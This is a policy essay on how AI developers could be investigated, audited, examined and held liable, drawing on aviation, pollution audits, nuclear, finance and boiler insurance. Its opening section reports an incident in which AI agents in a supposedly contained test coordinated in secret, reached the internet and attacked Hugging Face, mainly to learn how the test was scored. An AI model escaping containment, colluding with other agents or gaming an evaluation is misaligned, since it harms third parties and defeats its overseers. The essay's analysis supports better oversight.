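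### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. About 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on a task by itself, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. They did this mainly to learn how the test was scored.

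Reporting laws ought to catch this kind of event, but a Californian official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily on 21 July, two days after noticing suspicious activity on its own systems. The company then let three outsiders investigate: two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked. The table compares those terms with the NTSB's.

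| | NTSB inquiry into a crash | METR and Redwood inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions? | The NTSB | OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven; OpenAI set the dates |
| What can investigators see? | Wreckage, recordings and company records, by legal right | What OpenAI supplied: about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and talks with nine researchers |
| Who controls the report? | The NTSB's members vote on it | The investigators wrote it, but OpenAI could remove anything non-public |
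| Can they judge the company's safeguards and response? | Yes | No |

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, though it gave them about $400,000 of free computing to analyse the transcripts. They say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. The later visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly.

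The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making errors and taking the agents' side too readily, and they can't rule out that it misled them. An official investigator would face the same problem, and should at least be able to use a model from a different developer.

OpenAI's own account, published the same day, 26 August, contains the most useful lesson for other companies. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a similar message board, and they decided not to stop the test. Agents overloaded an internal system on 4 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July after OpenAI repaired it. The leaders responsible for responding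 to incidents had not understood what the messages meant.

OpenAI therefore had near misses similar to the one before the TWA crash, but its warning didn't reach the right people even within one company. METR and Redwood couldn't examine this failure because the agreed questions didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or response. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check key findings, but outsiders with no client to please should have been able to ask why staff let the tests continue.

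After the incident, OpenAI tightened its networks and extended its automatic monitoring of what models write as they reason. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI believes the extended monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. METR has urged all AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

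OpenAI has asked for stricter rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The simplest improvement would be to make developers report whenever a model gets out of the environment meant to contain it, even if it does no damage, since applying that rule doesn't require judging the model's intentions.

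### Why AI accidents are harder to learn from

A plane crash happens at a known place and time, but much of the harm people fear from chatbots does not. Suppose an update raises the share of conversations that feed a user's delusions from one in 100,000 to two in 100,000. With a billion conversations a week, that would mean 10,000 more such conversations each week, but no single one would look like an accident. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users caused this kind of problem. Incident reports will mostly miss such harm, so developers would also need to measure how often it occurs and report when it passes a set limit. British banks already have to set limits on how much disruption to their important services is tolerable.

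The cause of an AI accident can also be hard to trace. Crash investigators have the flight recorders and know who built the plane, but an AI agent may run on one company's model, inside another company's product, using a third company's tools. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that the companies monitoring an agent may never see its downstream effects. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, there may be no record of what it did.

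Some of the worst harm is deliberate. The Aviation Safety Reporting System offers no protection to criminals, and when a crash turns out to be an attack, the FBI takes over the investigation. AI incident reporting should separate crimes from accidents in a similar way, because criminals won't report themselves, and the details of how they got past a model's safeguards should go to the police and other developers rather than to the public.

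Finally, airlines gain a lot from each other's safety. They fly the same Boeing and Airbus planes into the same airports, and a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. But if OpenAI has a scandal, some of its customers may move to Anthropic, and a full account of the cause might reveal how OpenAI trains its models. AI companies do share an interest in avoiding a disaster that brings harsh laws on all of them, but that is a weaker reason to help a rival in the short term. The same interest drove nuclear operators to inspect each other after 1979.

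AI developers have more to gain from sharing what they learn about containing agents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement. In June, OpenAI's agents took over an internal system through a flaw in software from another company, JFrog. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July so that JFrog could fix it for its other customers too. A shared reporting system for AI should probably start with failures like these, because a developer can describe them without giving away how it makes its models better.

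## Who should check the developers, and who should pay the checker?

The outsiders who investigated the attack on Hugging Face took no payment from OpenAI, but most people who check companies for a living can't afford to refuse payment from the companies they check. In a typical third-party audit, where the examiner is neither the company nor its regulator, the company chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company.

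### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has made its more polluting plants hire an auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state's pollution regulator. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit cost about 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

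Duflo and her colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, so the plant had no say over the fee.
3. Engineers from technical colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
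4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules. In 29 percent of audits there, auditors falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from finding better auditors.

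About six months after the last audits, emissions at plants under the new rules were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old rules, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Those plants risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for large violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the plants got all four at once. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. An auditor on higher pay could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and a plant free to choose its auditor would still look for a lenient one. The researchers also warn that the results may not hold in other industries. The results persuaded Gujarat's regulator, which adopted random assignment in 2015.

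### What would carry over to AI

Gujarat had more than 30 licensed audit firms, but only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for severe dangers. Assigning them at random would therefore provide little variety, though it would still stop a developer from picking the most lenient one.

An auditor's work should be easier to repeat with AI than with pollution, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team, whereas a factory's smoke changes from week to week. But a test of dangerous abilities only establishes a minimum for what the model can do, unlike a pollution reading, which has a right answer. A team that can't get a model to help design a virus may not have tried hard enough. A second test should therefore count against the first auditor mainly when it finds a danger that the first one missed.

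The second team would also have to repeat more than 20 percent of the work. An auditor in Gujarat who faked the readings from ten visits ran about an 89 percent risk of having at least one visit repeated (1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89). At the same rate, an AI auditor who examined two models a year would run only a 36 percent risk. There are few enough frontier models that a second team could repeat part of every audit.

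Money shouldn't be an obstacle to auditing AI developers. If a thorough audit cost $20 million per developer each year, auditing ten developers would cost $200 million a year, which OpenAI takes in about every day and a half. A levy on all ten could pay for the audits, as long as no developer's share depended on what the auditor found.

Gujarat's punishments are harder to copy. Honest audits reduced pollution there because the regulator could close a plant, but the fines in the new American state laws on AI are tiny by comparison. Honest auditors would tell a state more about its developers but might not change how those developers behave.

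### Rating agencies and Boeing's engineers

Until about 1970, investors paid credit rating agencies to judge how likely a borrower was to repay. The agencies then began charging the borrowers instead. By the 2000s, a bank that packaged home loans into securities could take its business to whichever agency offered the best grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that Moody's gave its top grade to about 30 mortgage-related securities every working day in 2006 and later downgraded 83 percent of them.

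The agencies also had poor models of house prices, so the fees don't explain every mistake. But some research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests the fees affected ratings. At one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgments than the team that dealt with new business. Another study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

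In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law ordered a study instead, and borrowers still choose their rating agencies.

Because of the rating agencies' record, Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would rather copy Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods and other products. But manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories too. One reason it stayed credible is that fire insurers backed it from the 1890s, and they lost money whenever a product it had passed caused a fire. It also inspects factories without warning. So a tester can take a company's money and stay honest if somebody else relies on the results and soon finds out when they are wrong. That works for electrical goods, but a model that could help with a biological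 attack might be on sale for years before anyone discovered that its auditor had been careless.

Some regulators let a company's own employees do the checking. The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's staff to approve parts on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any outsider, and flying became very safe under this system. But the manufacturer pays and manages them. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure.

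While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing gave more power to software that could push the plane's nose down, and let it act on data from a single sensor. FAA staff who assessed the plane did not fully understand the change. False readings triggered the software on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had fewer than 50 people to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. Congress has since required the FAA to approve each of these employees and banned manufacturers from interfering with their work.

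AI developers' own staff do most of the testing of frontier models, with much less supervision than Boeing's engineers had. A regulator should use what these employees know. But it also needs enough specialists of its own to notice what they have left out, and a law that stops managers from pressuring the employees who do the testing.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Other power companies feared that one more accident anywhere could turn the public against all their plants. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects and grades every American nuclear plant about every two years, using teams that include staff from other plants. INPO doesn't publish its grades, but the companies' chief executives hear each other's results at a yearly meeting,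 and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

In 1980, the average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns. By the late 1990s, it had fewer than one a year. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules after the accident, and a company loses money whenever its reactor stops.

The main study of INPO is *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees. Its account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure needs a regulator behind it. INPO criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and the company's top executives left.

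AI developers also have reason to fear each other's accidents. But most American power companies in 1979 had a regional monopoly, so they could let in another company's engineer without losing customers. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn things worth billions of dollars to Google. Developers can much more easily review each other's finished models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models and published the faults they found.

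### How FINRA makes its rules binding

A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does this for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its members fund it through fees based largely on their revenue, staff and trading, so it doesn't depend on Congress for annual funding.

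FINRA's power comes from federal law, which generally bars firms from dealing in securities with the public unless they join. FINRA can inspect and fine its members. It can also expel them, which usually puts them out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its punishments, and inspects it. People from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

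The government's role has grown over time. Congress expanded the SEC's powers over self-regulators in 1975, after gaps in their work had become clear (Cato Institute, 2026). A country that copies FINRA will probably end up with more government control than it planned.

FINRA's results are mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) studied the records of American financial advisers and found that about half of those who commit misconduct lose their jobs, and that 44 percent of these find another job in the industry within a year. Their findings don't show how advisers would behave without FINRA. They could do the study only because FINRA publishes the records, which INPO would not do.

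FINRA's powers are also being challenged in court. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objects that FINRA enforces federal law although none of its officials hold office in the way the Constitution requires. The Cato Institute notes that in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably can't use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC has reviewed the case. An AI body under the same constraint could test models quickly, but would have to wait for a government agency's review before expelling anyone.

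### A FINRA for AI?

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

Days later, news broke that the Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped design an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan was with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Silicon Valley leaders had complained about the government's improvised moves to slow the release of new models.

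Three specialists gave detailed advice on the design in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. Two of them had been the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency and the chief AI adviser of the federal standards institute. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think a body like FINRA could work, but they fear a repeat of the rating agencies. They would divide the work into three parts:

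- Writing the standards for what counts as safe or tested. No money from AI companies should pay for this.
- Building shared testing tools. AI companies should pay for this, through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- Testing the models. Public-interest institutions should do this, for example RAND for national security together with the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights.

Developers would commit to providing both money and access for several years, including access to models that only their own staff use. A company that disliked a result could then not quietly withdraw its money or its access. Nguyen and colleagues also want the checking body to certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model is soon out of date.

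A body with early access to every frontier model would face a secrecy problem that FINRA never had. It would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would themselves be dangerous. The article recommends deciding in advance which results to publish, which to share only with the developer, and which to classify. A small group of intelligence staff could suggest threats to test for, but the government would not write the tests.

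This is good advice, and having a second team repeat some of the tests, as in Gujarat, would improve it. But neither Hassabis's proposal nor the article accounts for how few frontier developers there are. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms and few people will notice. If an AI body had ten members and two of them paid most of its fees, expelling either would be very hard, because many businesses would lose a service they depend on and the body would lose much of its budget. It would need smaller penalties that it could impose in practice, such as delaying a single release.

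Membership also wouldn't bind a foreign developer that publishes its weights, because Americans could download the model anyway.

Supporters of the idea answer that the alternatives are worse. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* points out that such a body can use fees to pay for evaluators without waiting for Congress, and can update its tests as the technology changes. A Lawfare article suggests that choosing the governing board's members may be the most important decision, because the board would write the rules. The article favors putting the government supervisor in the Commerce Department rather than the SEC.

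It is unclear whether the White House still wants such a body. On 18 August, Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) discussed a plan "reportedly under White House review" on *Lawfare Daily*. That month the administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing models before release, which doesn't need a new regulator.

Some members of Congress prefer private auditors. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a House bill drafted in July, defines catastrophic risk much as California does. It would require developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to get an independent audit every year, according to a summary of the bill, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Under an earlier House draft, a centre in the Commerce Department would have licensed the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan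 AI regulation bill*. Licences keep out incompetent auditors, but Gujarat's licensed auditors still misreported pollution.

In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked the Senate to require independent audits. They also insisted that the government, not AI companies, set the standards. That would rule out a body whose members write their own rules, though perhaps not one like FINRA, whose rules need a federal agency's approval.

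### Outside auditors and resident examiners

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026), outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the short, limited-access tests that outsiders do now, and the highest would be strict enough for rival countries to rely on in a treaty. These levels are useful for thinking about cost, because a city that wants a chatbot for its library doesn't need the same assurance as a government worried about cyberattacks.

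In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024) studied nine other auditing regimes to work out which checks a government should do itself. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings, because these tests involve sensitive information and a developer's claims are expensive to verify. Private auditors under public supervision could test models from the outside and check a company's management and security, as they already do in other industries. Stein and colleagues estimate that a government as large as the United States might need hundreds of staff for its part of the auditing.

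*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) calls for dedicated teams of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models during development. Its precedents are the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. The examiners would deal only with national security. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazards, modelled partly on biosafety levels, with required safeguards for each level. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks in military AI could have to pay for the harm.

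The copy on the Washington Sun's website names no author or organisation, so it isn't clear whose proposal this is. The proposal also doesn't specify who would pay the examiners or whether they could stop a release.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario* uses a story about an invented company to fill in such details for the group's own, similar plan. Ten to twelve examiners work permanently at the company. They don't approve research or sit in on product decisions, but they know the company well enough to ask why a test that used to take six weeks now takes two. A separate team of specialists gets 30 days to test each new model before the company's own staff use it, and validates the company's tests again before release. This team works on a version of the model without safeguards and uses tests the company has never seen. If it finds nothing in 30 days, the company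 may go ahead.

The story also includes a check similar to Gujarat's repeat readings. Every quarter, the company reports the share of its research that AI does by itself, and the examiners file their own estimate. If the two numbers are far apart, somebody has to explain why. This check needs few resources and could work without the rest of the plan.

Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) compared similar American banks that received different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. The banks that received more attention made safer loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly.

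But examiners can see a problem and still not get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners can also miss problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving about a centimetre of lining to hold back the pressure. The resident inspectors had not caught it, and neither had the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own safety body.

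Examiners who work inside one company for years may also come to see things as the company does. Moving them between companies would help, although developers would worry about admitting an examiner who knows a competitor's secrets. Developers can offer a good examiner several times a government salary. Banning examiners from taking a job with a company soon after examining it would reduce the temptation, but would put some people off becoming examiners.

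Some developers already give outsiders access. Lorica notes that Anthropic has begun to give METR researchers access similar to what its own employees have. This is a good way to learn what examiners need to see, but Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

### What the tests reward

An honest checker with full access still needs a good test. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how developers respond to the tests that others use to judge them. The simulation includes six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funders and 51 groups of customers, and it runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. In one version language models make the organisations' decisions, and in another fixed rules do. The customers always follow fixed rules.

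Each developer's model has six abilities: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and working as an agent. A model's benchmark score is a weighted sum of these abilities plus some random error, and the evaluator publishes only each developer's best score so far. Developers learn from their scores which abilities the benchmark rewards, and they divide their budgets between research, safety and the product. Customers care about a different mix of abilities. The main result is the gap between a model's score and how satisfied its customers are.

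A simplified example with two abilities and one kind of customer shows how the gap arises. Suppose a model has 90 points for reasoning and 50 for safety, and the customer's needs are 40 percent reasoning and 60 percent safety. Her satisfaction is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 50, or 66 points.

| Benchmark | Weight on reasoning | Weight on safety | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 70% | 30% | 78 | 12 |
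| Private, version A | 50% | 50% | 70 | 4 |
| Private, version B | 90% | 10% | 86 | 20 |

Dave and colleagues used the simulation to compare public benchmarks with ones whose questions and weights are hidden from developers. Keeping a benchmark private reduced the gap in most cases, as in version A. It widened the gap for a few benchmarks, as in version B, because the hidden weights gave more credit to the wrong abilities.

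The researchers rightly treat these results as hypotheses, because the gap depends partly on numbers they chose. They also didn't vary who pays the evaluator, so the simulation provides no evidence on that choice. But it does suggest that keeping a test secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, also makes it harder for anyone else to notice that the test measures the wrong thing. An auditor could reduce this problem by publishing what each test is meant to measure and releasing old questions once they are no longer in use, so that other researchers can criticise them.

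### Comparing the arrangements

The table rates each arrangement as it would probably work for frontier developers.

| Who checks | Independence | Expertise | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff, on a regulator's behalf (Boeing) | Low | High | Full | Fast |
| An auditor the developer chooses and pays (rating agencies) | Low | Varies | Whatever the contract allows | Fast |
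| An auditor the regulator assigns and a common fund pays (Gujarat) | High, if a second team repeats some of the work | Varies, with few AI auditors so far | Whatever the law requires | Moderate |
| Other developers (INPO) | Medium | High | Limited by trade secrets | Slow |
| An industry body under a government agency (FINRA) | Medium, depending on the board and on who pays most | High, since fees can pay good salaries | Compulsory for members | Fast to test, slower to expel |
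| Government examiners inside the company (large banks) | High at first, with a risk that it fades | Hard to recruit | Full | Fast to notice, sometimes slow to act |

The easiest improvement is to stop developers from choosing their auditors. Illinois will require yearly audits anyway, so it could keep a list of qualified auditors, assign one to each developer, collect the fees in advance, and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. None of this needs a new federal agency, and other states could share the same auditors.

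Resident examiners cost more and are harder to find, so they make sense only for the few companies with the most capable models. Unlike a yearly auditor, they can question a decision on the day staff make it. An examiner at OpenAI could have asked in June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, why staff were letting a test continue after finding the agents' message board.

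## Who should pay for very large harms?

Auditors and examiners can make a disaster less likely, but somebody still has to pay if one happens. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, though a weaker one when the harm could exceed everything the company owns.

### A loss bigger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $10 billion is about to release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in harm. If that harm occurs, a court can take all $10 billion, but the shareholders don't have to pay the rest. The developer could halve the risk by spending $1 billion on precautions.

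| | Society | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $500 billion | $10 billion |
| Average loss at a 1 percent risk | $5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Gain from halving the risk | $2.5 billion | $0.05 billion |

Society would gain two and a half times what the precautions cost, but the developer would pay no more than $50 million for them. Lawyers call this the judgment-proof problem.

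Even the richest AI developers might be unable to pay for a very large harm. OpenAI's valuation was close to $1.4 trillion in late 2026, but much of that value depends on models it hasn't built yet, and the valuation would shrink quickly after a disaster, just as the victims were making their claims. The tobacco companies, by contrast, could promise states more than $200 billion because they went on selling cigarettes.

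Compulsory insurance can restore some of the incentive. If the developer had to insure against $200 billion of harm, a fair premium would be $2 billion at a 1 percent risk and $1 billion at half that risk, so the precautions would pay for themselves. But the insurer must be able to tell whether the developer has taken them. Otherwise it will charge the same premium either way, and the developer will save nothing on premiums by being careful.

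### The nuclear industry's shared bill

In the 1950s, American power companies and reactor makers would not build nuclear plants without a limit on what they might owe after an accident. Congress gave them one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the current version works. A reactor's owner takes on all the liability to the public, so victims don't have to work out which supplier made the faulty part. After a severe release of radiation, the owner also gives up most of its legal defences. The money to compensate victims comes in layers.

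| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the plant that had the accident | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, 5 percent more | About $750 million |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Whoever Congress chooses | No set amount |

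Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident. They pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years.

The first layer has worked well on a small scale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has yet needed the second layer. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that American owners would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident.

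Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners don't have to insure against the worst accidents. Nobody disputes that the cap saves owners money, but estimates of how much vary widely. The Congressional Budget Office concluded in 2008 that the subsidy was probably worth less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. An older federal estimate, which Grist quotes, was several times higher, at roughly $30 million per reactor a year in 1991 dollars. The size of the subsidy depends on how likely a very large accident is, and there have been too few such accidents to tell.

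The best defence of the system is that sharing the cost of accidents gives owners a reason to watch each other. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, calls the arrangement a "suicide pact" and credits it with the creation of INPO, the industry's inspection body, in 1979. The law probably deserves less credit than that, because an owner could then owe at most $5 million per reactor for another owner's accident, and the owners had more to fear from public opinion.

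Insurance makes it hard for an owner to ignore INPO today. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up each reactor site. Only one insurer sells that coverage. The power companies own it, and its members have to belong to INPO.

### Insurers who inspected boilers

Insurers were inspecting dangerous machines long before the first nuclear reactor. In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, describes how Congress responded. A law passed that year told local judges to appoint inspectors but did not say what made a boiler safe. Most people who understood boilers had a financial interest in building them, which disqualified them from inspecting. In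 1852 a stricter law listed the permitted materials, required inspectors to test boilers with water under pressure, and required engineers and pilots to hold licences.

Enforcement stayed patchy. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, overloaded and running on a badly repaired boiler, exploded near Memphis, killing an estimated 1,700 or more people. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service.

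Private insurers took up the same work on land. In the 1850s mill owners in Manchester, England, formed an association to inspect their boilers, and in 1866 a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its inspectors examined each boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterward. They could demand repairs, and the company could cancel the policy if the owner refused. Unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, an insurer that approved a bad boiler had to pay if the boiler blew up.

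There is stronger evidence that government inspections prevented explosions than that insurers' inspections did. The historian John Burke (1966) found that deaths in steamboat accidents were about a third lower in the eight years after the 1852 law than in the eight years before. Insurers also reported few explosions among the boilers they covered. But they turned away the worst boilers, and careful owners were probably more likely to buy insurance, so we can't tell from these reports how much the insurers' inspections helped.

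Inspectors also missed defects they could not see. In 1905 a boiler with a crack hidden inside a riveted seam exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state then wrote detailed rules for building boilers, and engineers followed with a national code.

The article's other main case, meat inspection, shows why it matters who pays. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* damaged the industry's reputation in 1906, the biggest meatpackers supported federal inspection on condition that taxpayers paid for it. A packer therefore saved nothing on inspections by running a cleaner plant, whereas an insurer can charge less for a safer boiler.

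The article's broader lesson from steamboats is that safety laws need precise standards and a central body to enforce them. It criticizes SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, for leaving important details to be settled later, as the 1838 law did. The criticism is fair, but Congress could write precise rules in 1852 partly because engineers already knew how to test a boiler, and no one has an equally reliable test for whether an AI model is safe.

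### Trout's two proposals

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear liability system to frontier AI. The proposed rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the model's developer would be liable, even if another company had built a product on the model, and victims would not have to prove that the developer had been careless. In return, the law would cap the amount the developer owed. Every frontier developer would have to carry insurance for this liability.

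Trout defends the cap on the grounds that a developer's assets already limit what it can pay. A legal cap set well above those assets, with insurance to match, would therefore make developers pay more than they would now. He guesses that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would mostly lead them to build less, without making them more careful. But in the example above, a developer that had to insure the whole $500 billion would save $2.5 billion by halving the risk, so it would gain from precautions that would not be worth their cost under a $200 billion cap.

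His argument for compulsory insurance is stronger. The developers who move fastest are likely to underestimate the danger most, so a distant threat of lawsuits does least to restrain the people who most need restraining. With compulsory insurance, they have to pay a definite premium now, whatever they believe about the danger.

Trout also expects insurers to inspect developers, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. Insurers often don't do this in other industries, because competitors can copy their research and customers resent being told what to do. He thinks these obstacles would disappear with AI, because the risk is so large that insurers would have to form a single pool, as they did for nuclear reactors. That pool would be a monopoly and could overcharge, so he suggests regulating premiums or letting developers insure each other.

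Some harms are too large for any insurer to cover. For these, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure developers and charge them a fee for each large training run based on its risk. The nuclear law is a poor model for this fee. The government used to charge each plant according to its maximum power output, so owners could not lower their fee by running the plant more safely.

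Trout would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. Experts earn a bonus for answers that are more common than the group predicted. If experts expect 10 percent of their colleagues to call a risk high and 25 percent do, those 25 percent get the bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so each expert expects her real view to be more common than the group predicts. Honesty is therefore her best strategy if most of the others are honest. A developer would still want to understate the risk to lower its fee, so Trout suggests leaving each developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee.

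This is clever, but it rewards honesty rather than accuracy. If nearly all the experts are wrong about a danger, the fee will be wrong too, and there won't be a record of past disasters to correct it with.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would rather let courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a much larger one. Trout replies that this may violate the Constitution's due process guarantee, that judges and juries would struggle to estimate the larger risk, and that companies might spend money on better lawyers instead of safety. But Weil's approach has the advantage of using evidence from an accident that actually happened.

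### Why AI is harder to insure

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Boiler insurers learned from thousands of boilers, some of which exploded every year. Nuclear insurers have few accidents to study, but engineers can trace how a failed pump might lead to a melted core, while nobody can trace with any confidence how a frontier model might cause a catastrophe.

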